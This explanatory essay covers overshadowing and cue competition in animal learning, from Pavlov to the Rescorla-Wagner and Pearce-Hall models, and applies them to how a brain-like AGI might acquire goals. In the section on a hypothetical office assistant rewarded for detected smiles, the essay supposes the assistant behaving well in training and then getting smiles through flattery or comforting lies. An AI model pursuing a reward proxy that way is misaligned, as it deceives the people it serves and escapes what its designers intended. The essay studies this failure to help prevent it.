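# Overshadowing by salient cues as a model of proxy capture

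## What is overshadowing, and what has it to do with an AI's goals?

Overshadowing is a finding from the study of learning that when two signals come together before an important event, animals and people usually learn a lot about the more noticeable signal and rather little about the other. In a typical experiment, a rat repeatedly hears a loud noise and sees a dim light at the same moment, followed by a brief electric shock. The experimenter then presents the noise and the light separately. The rat freezes at the noise but hardly reacts to the light, even though the light preceded every shock and was as good a warning as the noise.

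The noise and the light are cues, which textbooks call conditioned stimuli. A cue is present before an outcome and can come to predict it. The shock is the outcome, or unconditioned stimulus; in other experiments it is food. A cue's associative strength, written V, is how strongly the learner takes the cue to predict the outcome. Experimenters can't observe V directly, so they infer it from how much the animal freezes or salivates. A cue's salience, written α (alpha), is how readily the learner learns about it. A cue has some salience before training starts, whereas its associative strength comes from training. For example, a deafening noise that never precedes anything is salient but predicts nothing.

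A weak reaction to the light could be due to overshadowing, or the light could be too dim for a rat to learn much about even without the noise. To find out which, the experimenter needs a second group of rats that gets the same light, shock and number of trials, but no noise. Suppose these rats freeze for half of the test when the light comes on, while the rats trained with both noise and light freeze for a tenth of it; the difference is the overshadowing. If both groups froze for a tenth of the test, the light would be a poor cue and the noise would not explain the weak reaction.

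Blocking looks similar, but it depends on the order of training. The experimenter first pairs the noise alone with the shock until the rat fears it, and only then adds the light. The rat learns little about the light because the noise already predicts the shock. Leon Kamin reported blocking in 1969, and Mackintosh (2003), in *Pavlov and Associationism*, calls it the standard example of competition between cues. He considers overshadowing an equally important example, and it requires no earlier training on either cue, only that one be more salient. The Rescorla-Wagner model of 1972, the most widely accepted account of the two effects, explains both by a single prediction error (the outcome received minus the outcome predicted by all the cues present).

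### The original observation

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov (1927) described one stimulus overshadowing another in *Conditioned Reflexes*. His laboratory counted drops of saliva from dogs that had learned to expect food, or acid in the mouth, after a signal. His colleague Palladin applied cold (0°C) and a touch to a dog's skin together, before the acid. Afterwards, the touch alone drew as much saliva as the pair, and the cold alone drew none. Another colleague, Zeliony, combined three electric lamps in a slightly darkened room with a tuning fork muffled in a wool-lined box, followed by food. The lamps alone had no effect. More training with the pair did not help the weaker cue.

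These two experiments don't show whether the stronger stimulus obscures the weaker one, because there is no obvious way to compare the loudness of a sound with the brightness of a light. Pairs of sounds avoid this problem. When Zeliony combined a whistle with a tone that seemed equally loud to the human ear, each later drew 19 drops of saliva in a minute on its own. When he combined the same whistle with a weaker tone, the whistle drew seven drops in half a minute and the tone drew one. Pavlov concluded that the difference in strength determines which sound obscures the other. He then assumed that the same is true across the senses, and inferred that for these dogs touch is stronger than cold and sound is stronger than light.

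The evidence from the two sounds is fairly good because the experimenter set their loudness in advance, although by human hearing, and the same lecture reports that dogs respond to tones too high for any person to hear. The extension to other senses is close to circular, because the reason given for calling touch the stronger cue is that it overshadows cold. Pavlov recognised that the assumption needed a test and proposed pairing a very weak sound with a very strong light to see whether the light would then overshadow the sound.

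An overshadowed cue can still contribute to the response. Palladin then occasionally presented the stronger cue alone, without the outcome, while the outcome continued to follow the pair every time. Eventually the stronger cue alone drew no response, but the pair was as effective as before, so the weaker cue must have been contributing something that testing it alone did not reveal.

In another experiment, which the laboratory ran only once, a dog learned about each cue separately before the two appeared together, and no overshadowing occurred. Pavlov took this to mean that a stronger cue prevents a weaker one from forming a connection with the outcome but does not disturb an existing one. He thought the mechanism was probably some form of inhibition and promised to examine it in a later lecture, but Mackintosh could not find that examination.

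Pavlov's experiments fall short of the standard set by the two groups of rats. Mackintosh points out that Pavlov's laboratory always worked with single animals, whereas a proper control requires separate groups. Pavlov did say it was obvious that the cold or the lamps could acquire a powerful effect if the dog encountered them on their own, which is plausible but weaker evidence than a measured comparison. Even so, Mackintosh judges the findings to be readily reproducible.

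For decades it was unclear how general overshadowing and blocking are. In a master's thesis at McMaster University, Theodor (1965) compared overshadowing with Clark Hull's 1943 idea that the response strengths of separate cues add up, and asked which is the general case when cues are presented together. Theodor began by suspecting that salience might also affect blocking, because if cues compete for attention, an animal should learn about an added cue more easily when the cue trained first is weaker.

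### Where a brain-like AGI would get its goals

The dog experiments are relevant to AI because of one proposal about how a future AI might acquire goals. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, asks what would happen if someone built a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and thinks by principles similar to the human brain's. In his account, the brain runs a variation on model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. It learns from reward and also learns a model of the world that it can use for planning.

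Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, produces little of use at birth and improves with experience. It contains a world-model, a large and growing store of concepts and their relations, and a value function, which rates how good the current thought or plan is. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, learns very little. It carries out rules that evolution fixed, and one of its outputs is reward, which is negative for pain and positive for eating when hungry. In a brain-like AGI, the programmers would write those rules themselves. Byrnes describes a "reward function slot" in the source code where they can put whatever they want. A reward computed by code they write there is a hand-coded reward.

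The difficulty with this arrangement is that the Steering Subsystem has to respond to concepts it does not contain. An essay in Asterisk on Byrnes's work gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The shame that follows comes in large part from the Steering Subsystem, which has no concept of a scientist, of admiration or of status. The Learning Subsystem picks up those patterns over a lifetime, and no innate rule can specify beforehand which neurons will store them.

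Byrnes fills the gap with learned predictors that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem. As Asterisk describes it, a predictor keeps its connections from inputs that help the prediction, and its connections from unhelpful inputs weaken. There may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for things as specific as goosebumps or crying. One of them, the value function, predicts something like how rewarding the current thought is overall.

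The rat has one shock to predict from two cues, and the value function is in a fairly similar position, with one reward to predict from many active concepts. Credit assignment is the process that determines which of those concepts gain value when the reward arrives. Byrnes's first approximation to it is that whatever thought is active at the time gets the credit.

It also follows that the goals of a brain-like AGI would attach to concepts in its world-model and not to the reward code. When the AGI considers a plan, the events in the plan have not happened, so there is nothing yet for a sensor to detect and reward. What exists at that moment is a thought made of concepts, and the value function rates it according to whatever past rewards have taught it. Byrnes's own example is cocaine. A person who has read that cocaine causes intense feelings does not crave it on that account, because credit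 assignment responds strongly to having the experience and hardly at all to reading about it. The Steering Subsystem can override the learned rating on the spot: in a person with bad nausea, even the plan to eat cake loses its appeal. But it has no access to the concepts themselves, and works from its own senses and the predictions of the Thought Assessors. (An AGI could also have a concept of its own reward, and that concept could gain value like any other. It would still be a learned concept.)

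It is uncertain how much of this is true of real brains. An otherwise sympathetic essay in Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Some evidence does fit the theory. The essay cites a 2023 survey of the mouse brain that found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, about where one would expect many special-purpose innate rules. It is also uncertain whether anyone will build such a system. Byrnes expects AI research to converge on a brain-like design, but many researchers think that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, can reach general intelligence without one. If they are right, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

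### The smile and the help

Suppose a company builds an office assistant on this plan. The designers want it to value people getting help, but they do not know how to write code that detects help, since whether someone got help depends on what that person needed and perhaps on how things turn out a month later. They can write code that detects a smile, so they install a camera and reward the assistant whenever the camera picks one up.

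This works well in training. When the assistant finds a lost file or fixes a travel booking, the person smiles and the assistant receives the reward. At that moment, at least two relevant concepts are active in the assistant's world-model: that the person got help and that the person is smiling.

The intended concept is people getting help, which is what the designers want the system to value. The smile is a proxy because it accompanies help in training but can also occur without it, as when someone is flattered or told a comforting lie. If the smile gains most of the learned value, the result is proxy capture. Such an assistant could look well behaved throughout training, since helping people would be its way of getting smiles. It would start to misbehave when it found an easier way to get them.

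Set beside the rat, the example looks like this:

| | The rat | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| More salient cue | Loud noise | The person smiles |
| Less salient cue | Dim light | The person gets help |
| Outcome | Shock | Hand-coded reward |
| Test | Light alone | A chance to help when nobody will smile |
| Control group | Light and shock, no noise | Help and reward, no visible smile |

The top two rows contain the assumption that a smile is more salient than help to an artificial value function. So far, this is only a guess from how things seem to people. With a rat, an experimenter can arrange for a loud noise to be more salient than a dim light and check that it is.

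The control group in this case would be a second assistant that is rewarded for helping people whose faces it cannot see. If that assistant also failed to value help, perhaps because its concept of help was too vague to learn about, then the smile would not have caused the original failure, and the designers would have a problem other than overshadowing.

Byrnes's post *The technical alignment problem* distinguishes outer from inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the reward reflects how well the AGI is following its designers' intentions. Inner alignment means that the value the AGI gives to an imagined plan accurately reflects the reward that plan would trigger. The smile detector falls short on outer alignment because it rewards flattery as readily as help. On these definitions, an assistant that came to value smiles would be inner-aligned to a badly chosen reward. An assistant that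 came to value help would have the goal its designers wanted but would count as an inner alignment failure, because it would give a high value to helping people off camera, which would never be rewarded. The designers are in effect hoping that the value function learns something other than what their code measures.

That hope is not absurd, because the rewards alone do not determine which of the two concepts ends up with the value. As long as smiles and help always occur together in training, they have the same validity, meaning that they predict the presence or absence of the reward equally well. The noise and the light also had equal validity, and salience made the difference for the rat. The question is whether the same process would leave a brain-like AGI wanting smiles and largely indifferent to whether it had helped anyone.

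## Why does the more salient cue take most of the associative strength?

In the Rescorla-Wagner model, cues that occur together divide a single prediction error between them. The more salient cue gains strength faster, so by the time the animal fully expects the outcome and there is no error left to learn from, most of the strength belongs to that cue. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner set out the model in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (1972). On each trial, the associative strength of every cue present changes by

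ΔVᵢ = αᵢ × β × (λ − ΣV)

- ΔVᵢ is the change in the associative strength of cue i.
- αᵢ is the salience of cue i, a number between 0 and 1.
- β is the part of the learning rate that belongs to the outcome, also between 0 and 1.
- λ (lambda) is the most strength that the outcome can support. Modellers usually set it to 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 when it doesn't.
- ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present, so the bracket as a whole is the prediction error.

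Earlier models calculated the change in a cue's strength from that cue's own strength and ignored the other cues present. Rescorla and Wagner introduced the sum in the bracket, which is the only source of competition between cues in their model.

### Three trials with a noise and a light

Suppose the noise has a salience of 0.4 and the light 0.1, with β at 0.5 and λ at 1. Neither cue has any strength at the start. On the first trial the error is 1, so the noise gains 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.20 and the light gains 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. Together they now predict a quarter of the shock, which leaves an error of 0.75 for the second trial, when the noise gains 0.15 and the light 0.0375. The last column of the table is for a light trained without the noise.

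| Trial | Error at start of trial | Noise | Light | Light trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.0875 | 0.0975 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 0.4625 | 0.1156 | 0.1426 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.755 | 0.189 | 0.401 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.797 | 0.199 | 0.641 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The limit is easy to derive. On any one trial the noise and the light have the same β and the same error, so the noise always gains four times as much as the light. Since both started at zero, their strengths are always in the ratio of four to one. Learning stops when the two add up to λ, and the only numbers that do both are 0.8 and 0.2. For any number of cues that start at zero and always occur together, the final strength of each is

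Vᵢ = λ × αᵢ / Σα

where Σα is the sum of their saliences. β has dropped out, so a higher β gets the animal to the same split sooner. The absolute size of the saliences doesn't matter either. Saliences of 0.04 and 0.01 would also give 0.8 and 0.2, after roughly ten times as many trials.

When a cue is trained alone, its salience affects only how long learning takes. The noise alone would need 14 trials to reach a strength of 0.95 and the light alone would need 59, but both would go on to 1. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, point out that a model with fixed salience gives strong and weak cues learning curves with the same shape and end point. This agrees fairly well with the experimental record. Escobar and Miller (2004), in *A Review of the Empirical Laws of Basic Learning in Pavlovian Conditioning*, list as a general regularity that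 cue salience is related to how fast an animal acquires the response, whereas outcome salience is related to how strong the response finally becomes.

When the two cues are trained together, the light still gains strength at its own slow rate, but the noise removes most of the error before the light has gained much, and learning stops once the error is gone. The light therefore ends up weaker than the noise, whereas cues trained separately differ only in how fast they gain strength.

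The table also shows that overshadowing increases with the number of training trials. The light's associative strength is 19% lower than that of the light trained alone after three trials, and 69% lower after 20. Most of this increase comes from the control group, which keeps learning long after the other group has finished. There should be no overshadowing after a single trial, but some experiments contradict this prediction.

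### What else the formula implies

The noise loses something too. Trained alone it would reach 1, but with the light it stops at 0.8, so in this model overshadowing always goes both ways. Two equally salient cues would each end with half. (Mackintosh's experiments of 1976 support this for some pairs of cues and not for others.)

The formula assumes that neither cue has any strength to begin with. If one does, the cues divide only the difference between λ and their starting total, again in proportion to salience. Blocking is the extreme case, in which the noise already has a strength of 1 and nothing is left to divide. If the experimenter instead trains the light alone to a strength of 0.5 and then adds the noise, the noise gains 0.4 of the remaining 0.5 and the light gains 0.1. The light ends with a strength of 0.6 and the noise with 0.4, even though the noise is four times as salient.

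Pavlov's laboratory once trained a dog on each cue separately before combining them, and found no overshadowing. In the model, the stronger cue doesn't win in this case either, but the model also makes a prediction that Pavlov did not. If both cues arrive with a strength of 1, together they predict twice the outcome that occurs, so the error is −1 and both lose strength, with the more salient cue losing it faster. The noise falls by 0.8 to 0.2, and the light falls by 0.2 to 0.8. Experimenters call this procedure overexpectation training, and Sosa and Treviño describe a drop in responding as its typical result.

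A cue can also be too faint for the formula to apply. In *Discrimination learning with variable stimulus 'salience'*, Treviño, Aguilar-Garnica and colleagues (2011) modified the model so that λ falls as a cue's salience approaches a threshold. In their simulations with a threshold of 0.3, a cue below it never gained any strength. The light in the example, at 0.1, would therefore gain none even without the noise. The researchers had no animal data at that stage, but it is hardly controversial that an animal must be able to detect a cue before it can learn about it.

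### The same division in gradient descent

The derivation applies almost unchanged if we replace the rat with a neural network trained by gradient descent. This standard training method repeatedly changes each weight in the network by a small amount in whichever direction reduces the error.

Consider the simplest possible predictor. It has several inputs, each with an activity xᵢ, and it multiplies each activity by a learned weight wᵢ and adds up the results. If the outcome is λ and the training procedure minimises half the squared error, one step of gradient descent changes each weight by

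Δwᵢ = η × xᵢ × (λ − prediction)

where η is a small learning rate. The counterpart of associative strength is not the weight but what the input contributes to the prediction, which is wᵢ × xᵢ. Multiplying both sides by xᵢ gives the change in that contribution:

Δ(wᵢxᵢ) = η × xᵢ² × (λ − prediction)

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with η × xᵢ² in place of αᵢ × β. The activity is squared because a more active input changes its own weight more, and the network then multiplies that larger weight by the larger activity when it makes its prediction. An input's final share is therefore its squared activity divided by the sum of all the squared activities.

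With activities of 3 and 1, the shares of the prediction are 9/10 and 1/10. If η is 0.05 and λ is 1, the first step gives weights of 0.15 and 0.05, so the contributions are 0.45 and 0.05. The next step adds half as much to each weight, and the weights eventually settle at 0.3 and 0.1. The stronger input then contributes 0.9 and the weaker one 0.1, so three times the activity produces nine times the contribution. However, nine inputs with an activity of 1 would together contribute as much as one with an activity of 3.

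This ratio is the same for squared error and any other measure of error that depends only on the total prediction. All such measures change the weights in proportion to the cues' activities, so if the weights start at zero, the cues' contributions stay at nine to one throughout training.

The value function of a brain-like AGI is also a learned predictor with many inputs. Suppose it worked like this one, and the office assistant's concept of a smile were three times as active as its concept of help whenever the reward arrived. The assistant would later rate a smile without help at 0.9 and help without a smile at 0.1. The factor of three is invented, but no larger difference would be needed to produce this result. The rewards would not correct it, because any weights w₁ for the smile and w₂ for help that satisfy 3w₁ + w₂ = 1 predict every reward in training perfectly, including 0 for the smile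 and 1 for help. Gradient descent ends at 0.3 for the smile and 0.1 for help because it starts from zero and changes each weight in proportion to the activity of its input.

Research on neural networks supports part of this. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature, such as the background of a photograph, that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks. They broke the output down into features, each with an eigenvalue, and the network learns features with larger eigenvalues faster. In the simplest case they treat, the eigenvalue grows with the proportion of training examples that carry the feature and with the square of the feature's strength. Features with larger eigenvalues also have more influence on the output after training.

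Lim and colleagues found a similar pattern in small nonlinear networks trained on pictures. In one dataset, 95% of the handwritten digits from 0 to 4 had a small patch in the corner, against 5% of the digits from 5 to 9. The features with the largest eigenvalues concentrated on the patch. Unlike overshadowing, where the noise and the light occur equally often, these shortcuts come from groups of unequal size, with many examples that carry the shortcut and a few that don't. The shortcut's remaining influence after training also depends on how much the examples vary within each group. When Lim and colleagues made that variation very small, group size no longer affected the decision boundary. Their work therefore supports the claim about speed but doesn't test the values 0.9 and 0.1.

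*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports results that seem to conflict with the derivation for a linear predictor. The experiments used artificial datasets with two features, one easy for a model to extract and the other a better predictor of the label. Linear models showed relatively little bias toward the easy feature, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units made the models biased toward it. The share formula holds only when the two inputs always occur together. A feature that predicts less well must sometimes disagree with the better one, and the linear result is probably due to errors on those examples, which push the weights toward the better predictor.

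A linear model can still rely on a shortcut that sometimes disagrees with the label, even when another input predicts the label perfectly. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes an experiment in which a linear model had 300 inputs, including one perfect predictor. The model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the shortcut had a different relation to the label. It had used the shortcut where that worked and memorised the remaining examples. The paper attributes this to gradient descent's tendency to find the widest possible margin between the two classes when it minimises log-loss, a common measure of error for classifiers. Lim and colleagues doubt that this is the only major cause, because in their analysis shortcuts can dominate even when the training method controls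 the margin.

### Salience that depends on what a cue predicts

The explanation so far has treated saliences as fixed. Rescorla and Wagner allowed that a cue might lose salience if an animal repeatedly encountered it with no outcome, but they gave no rule for such changes and did not use them to explain competition between cues. Changes in salience are central to two later theories, which differ on which cues an animal should attend to.

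Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals attend more to the best available predictor. Pearce and Hall (1980), in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*, restate his rule in two parts. The strength of a cue changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ × (λ − Vᵢ)

and its salience αᵢ then rises if the cue predicted the outcome better than everything else present, and falls if it predicted the outcome worse or only equally well.

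The bracket now contains only the cue's own strength, so the cues no longer share an error. If the saliences stayed fixed, the noise and the light would both reach 1 and there would be no overshadowing. Overshadowing must therefore come entirely from changes in attention. On the first trial, both cues gain strength at their usual rates, again reaching 0.20 for the noise and 0.05 for the light with the same β of 0.5. The noise is now the better predictor, with an error of 0.80 against 0.95 for the light, so its salience goes up and the light's goes down.

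The rule gives the direction of the change in salience but not its size. If, for illustration, the noise's salience rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the light's falls from 0.1 to 0.05, their strengths after the second trial are 0.40 and about 0.07. That ratio is more than five to one, compared with exactly four to one in the Rescorla-Wagner model. The gap in salience grows again on the next trial. The noise's strength can reach 1, while the light's stays where it was when the animal stopped attending to the light. On this theory, then, the weaker cue does not reduce the strength that a much more salient cue can reach. But two equally good predictors would both lose salience, so equal cues can still overshadow each other.

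Some of the evidence for this kind of rule comes from blocking. Mackintosh trained rats to fear one cue, added a second for a single trial, and found that the rats learned as much about the added cue as rats without the earlier training. Blocking began only on later trials. This is hard to reconcile with Rescorla and Wagner's model, because the first cue already predicted the shock, so there should have been no prediction error. We would expect this result if the rats needed the first trial to learn that the added cue was the worse predictor.

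In a later experiment, Mackintosh, Bygrave and Picton gave six groups of rats four pairings of a light with a shock, then one or two trials with a tone added. Some groups received an unexpected second shock ten seconds after the first. This extra shock did not change what the rats learned about the tone on that trial, but if it came on the first tone trial, they learned more about the tone on the second. Pearce and Hall accept this as good evidence that the result of one trial determines how readily an animal learns about a cue on the next.

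Pearce and Hall did not accept Mackintosh's account of which cues gain salience. In their earlier experiments, rats first learned to expect a weak shock after a tone. When a stronger shock then followed the tone, these rats learned about it more slowly than rats that had first trained with a different cue. The tone had been the best predictor available, so Mackintosh's rule would have raised its salience. Pearce and Hall concluded that an animal stops processing a cue once it knows what follows, and resumes after a surprise. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, rats heard the tone twice without any shock just before the change, and then learned about the stronger shock as readily as the controls.

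In the Pearce-Hall model, the salience of a cue on one trial is the size of the prediction error on the trial before:

αᵢ (this trial) = |λ − ΣV| (previous trial)

ΔVᵢ = Sᵢ × αᵢ × λ

Sᵢ is the cue's intensity and stays constant, while αᵢ changes. Because αᵢ depends on the summed strength of all the cues present, the noise and the light always have the same αᵢ after their first trial together. Their gains therefore stay in the ratio of their intensities. If that ratio is four to one and the cues start out equally novel, the Pearce-Hall model keeps their strengths at four to one, and both cues end up weaker than they would have been alone, as in Rescorla and Wagner's model.

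The gap can narrow if the two cues have different histories. Suppose the noise has long been a reliable signal of a weak shock, and the experimenter then adds a new light and makes the shock stronger. On the first trial with both cues, the noise has almost no αᵢ while the light has the starting αᵢ of a new cue, so the light can gain more strength than the noise. This lasts for one trial, because the unexpectedly strong shock then gives both cues the same αᵢ.

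Pearce and Hall were not sure that αᵢ should depend on the summed strength, and they considered using the strength of the best single predictor instead. Learning would then continue until the noise alone predicted the whole shock, at which point the light's strength would be about 0.25. This version also predicts that equal cues would not overshadow each other. They kept the sum because there was only limited evidence for that prediction.

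Evidence from people mostly favours Mackintosh's side. *Uncertainty and Predictiveness Modulate Attention in Human Predictive Learning* cites a review that lists 18 articles in which people learned more readily about cues that had been good predictors. There is less evidence for an effect of uncertainty. One study found that people learned more readily about a cue with uncertain consequences, but a similar study did not, and unpublished attempts to replicate the positive result failed. But attention may not follow associative strength as closely as Mackintosh assumed. *The Role of Prediction in Learned Predictiveness* (Eatherington and Haselgrove, 2022) reports three eye-tracking experiments in which people saw one stimulus that always went with a target and another that did not. Participants consistently knew which was which, yet they looked more at the reliable stimulus only under some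 conditions.

### Recent models of dynamic salience

More recent models combine a fixed and a learned part. Sosa and Treviño build on one that Esber and Haselgrove published in 2011, which did better than its predecessors in a simulation study from 2023. In their notation, the effective salience of a cue is

α = φ + ε − k × V(pre)

The first term, φ, is the salience a cue has from its physical properties. The second, ε, is acquired salience, which grows in proportion to the cue's associative strength. It also grows when an expected outcome doesn't follow the cue, so a cue with an uncertain outcome can attract attention. The last term reduces salience when something else, such as the surroundings, already predicts the cue. The constant k, between 0 and 1, limits how much salience the cue can lose through familiarity.

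The salience a cue acquires as it gains strength speeds up further learning about it, but this doesn't increase the noise's share if both cues are new and acquired salience is strictly proportional to strength. After the first trial the noise has four times the strength of the light, so it also acquires four times the extra salience. Its physical salience was already four times the light's, so the ratio stays at four to one. The animal learns faster, but the strengths still end at 0.8 and 0.2. To widen the gap, a model needs a direct comparison between the cues, as in Mackintosh's rule, or an earlier difference in what the animal has learned about them.

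Familiarity is one such difference, and it can reverse the outcome. If the rat hears the noise many times with no consequence before training begins, it stops paying much attention to the noise, even though the noise is just as loud. With k set to 0.8, the noise's salience drops from 0.4 to almost 0.08, while the unfamiliar light keeps its 0.1. The final strengths are then about 0.44 for the noise and 0.56 for the light.

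Learned salience also changes the shape of the learning curve. In the simulations, the associative strength of a physically salient cue rises quickly and levels off, as in the Rescorla-Wagner model, but that of a faint cue follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and then faster as the cue acquires salience. Sosa and Treviño note that S-shaped curves do occur in experiments, although nobody has established that faint cues reliably produce them.

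The best evidence that salience changes comes from experiments on the order of training. Treviño and his colleagues trained mice to escape from water in a Y-shaped maze, where one picture marked the arm with a hidden platform and various others marked the arm without it. Two groups of mice saw the same pairs of pictures, but one group went from easily distinguished pairs to hard ones and the other went from hard to easy. The mice that started with easy pairs could still choose correctly when the pictures were very similar, whereas the other group performed at chance on equally similar pairs, though it reached a higher peak. Fixed saliences can't easily explain why the order matters so much. A model with both fixed and acquired salience fitted the learning curves better than simpler models did, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and people showed much the same pattern in a visual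 search task. However, these experiments tested how well subjects tell pictures apart, so they provide little evidence about how two cues on the same trial share credit for an outcome.

Jones and Haselgrove (2013) found that after ordinary overshadowing, the overshadowed cue was both weak and harder to learn about afterwards than a control cue. Mackintosh's rule predicts this, because under it the animal learns to ignore the worse predictor. So does the model with acquired salience, in which a cue that gains little strength also gains little salience. The Pearce-Hall model predicts it only if training stops before the animals that learned about the control cue fully expect the outcome. In that model, neither cue has any salience left once both groups fully expect the outcome.

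## When did salience decide the outcome in experiments?

In most experiments that trained animals on a noticeable cue and a fainter one together, the animals learned more about the noticeable cue, as the share formula predicts. The formula is less accurate about how much each cue reduces learning about the other. It also predicts the wrong direction for some combinations of smell and taste, where animals learned more about the weaker cue when it was paired with the other cue than when it was presented alone.

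### Light and noise in Kamin's rats

Much of the evidence comes from hungry rats working for food. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, trained rats to press a bar for pellets, which arrived every two and a half minutes on average. After ten hours, the rats pressed at a steady rate. Kamin then turned on a cue for three minutes, four times a day, and gave the rats a half-second shock at the end of each cue. Pressing still earned pellets and had no effect on the shock, but a rat that had learned to fear the cue stopped pressing while it was on.

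Kamin measured this fear with a suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the cue divided by the total number of presses during the cue and in the three minutes before it. If a rat presses 30 times before the cue and 10 times during it, the ratio is 10/40, or 0.25. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue made no difference and a ratio of 0 means the rat stopped pressing, so lower ratios indicate stronger learning.

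The cues were a ceiling light in an otherwise dark chamber and a white noise at one of two volumes. Kamin presented the light and the noise together before each shock, and later tested each one alone. Some rats received a shock of 1 milliampere and others received 4. The table gives the median ratios.

| Noise | Shock | Light alone | Noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud (80 dB) | 1 mA | 0.05 | 0.25 |
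| Soft (50 dB) | 1 mA | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Loud (80 dB) | 4 mA | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Soft (50 dB) | 4 mA | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |

With the weaker shock, the light almost completely overshadowed the soft noise. The rats kept pressing at nearly three quarters of their usual rate during the noise (a ratio of 0.42), compared with about 3% during the light. Kamin then trained rats from this experiment on the soft noise alone, and they learned to fear it no faster than rats that had never heard it, so eight trials with both cues seem to have taught them almost nothing about the noise. The share formula would give the noise a little strength, but perhaps too little for this test to detect.

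The result for the loud noise is harder to classify. Kamin did not consider it complete overshadowing, because the rats clearly feared both cues. But rats trained for 16 trials on the loud noise alone had a ratio of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for rats that had the same number of trials with the light as well. By the usual standard of a control group, the light had overshadowed the noise to some extent. (The comparison is rough, since the 0.02 comes from the last training trial and the 0.25 from a separate test.)

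The formula would not predict such an uneven result, because separate groups of rats learned about the light and the loud noise at nearly the same speed. The light disturbed the rats slightly before they had learned anything about it, but too little to explain the difference. Rats that had been trained only with the noise before a shock still had a ratio of 0.44 when they first saw the light.

Kamin's work also strengthens Pavlov's evidence. According to summaries of the records from Pavlov's laboratory, the dog in at least some of the overshadowing experiments had already been trained with the stronger stimulus, so blocking might explain those results. Kamin's rats were new to both cues, and the light still overshadowed the soft noise.

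Kamin thought overshadowing might be a kind of blocking that the experimenter doesn't arrange. Rats trained on the light alone had almost stopped pressing by the fifth trial, before rats trained on the soft noise alone had learned much. If rats learn at the same speeds when the cues come together, the light already predicts the shock by the time they would have learned about the noise. Rescorla and Wagner's shared prediction error works in much the same way.

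Kamin used a 4-milliampere shock to test whether the light overshadowed the soft noise because rats learned about the light faster. Rats learn quickly about any cue that precedes a very strong shock, so they should no longer learn about the light much faster than the noise. As he expected, the overshadowing disappeared, although the light and the noise had not changed. He concluded that relative intensity does not cause overshadowing directly, and that one can predict overshadowing from how fast separate groups learn about each cue.

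In the share formula, however, faster learning about both cues (a higher β) doesn't change how they finally divide the strength. The model can explain Kamin's result in another way, because a stronger shock also raises λ, the total strength that the cues can share. Suppose the light is nine times as salient as the soft noise and λ rises from 1 to 4. The noise's final strength then rises from 0.1 to 0.4, which might be enough to stop a rat from pressing. The light's strength would be 3.6, but the ratio can't fall below 0, so it wouldn't show the difference between the two cues.

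One of Kamin's blocking experiments fits this explanation. He used the 4-milliampere shock throughout, first with the noise alone and then with both cues. The rats' ratio for the light was 0.36, not significantly different from the 0.45 he found with the weaker shock, so cues can still compete when the shock is strong. In the model, a fully blocked cue gains nothing however strong the shock is, but an overshadowed cue always gets some share of the total.

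### Cues of equal and unequal salience

In Kamin's experiments, neither noise seems to have weakened conditioning to the light much, although the formula predicts some loss. Mackintosh's 1976 experiments, which also used lights, sounds and conditioned suppression in rats, tested whether cues overshadow each other. In the first experiment, two equally salient cues did, but a far more salient cue overshadowed its companion without being overshadowed itself.

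The formula fits the result for equal cues, and it also fits the one-sided result if the gap in salience was large enough. A cue 19 times as salient as its companion should lose only 5% of its strength, which would hardly show in a suppression ratio. Mackintosh's own theory of attention predicts both results without assuming such a large gap.

The second experiment is a bigger problem for the formula. How much the cues overshadowed each other depended on their absolute intensity, whereas the shares in the formula depend only on relative salience. The model does allow absolute salience to matter while learning is incomplete, but only in that more intense pairs should show mutual overshadowing sooner. If two cues each have a salience of 0.4 and β is 0.5, then after ten trials each is 44% weaker than it would have been alone. If each has a salience of 0.04, each is only 8% weaker. With enough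 training, the difference between intense and faint pairs should disappear.

### Small and large differences in pigeons

Salience depends on how easily an animal can tell one state of a cue from another, as well as on the cue's intensity. Miles (1970), in *Blocking the acquisition of control by an auditory stimulus with pretraining on brightness*, rewarded pigeons with grain for pecking a key when the key was bright and a tone was playing. The birds got nothing when the key was slightly dimmer and white noise replaced the tone. Brightness and sound therefore predicted the grain equally well.

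After 12 sessions, Miles tested the birds at four levels of brightness, with and without the tone. They made 89% of their pecks while the tone was on; 50% would have meant the tone made no difference. A second group had first spent 19 sessions learning to tell the two brightnesses apart without the tone. These birds made only 55% of their pecks during the tone, and their pecking depended more sharply on brightness.

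The contrast between the groups is an example of blocking. The first group also suggests that a clear change in sound can control pecking more than a small change in brightness does, but each group had only six birds, and no bird had the same amount of training on brightness alone. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much the tone reduced control by brightness. In 1973, Miles and Jenkins went on to vary the difference in brightness, and the tone gained less control over pecking when the two brightnesses were easier to tell apart.

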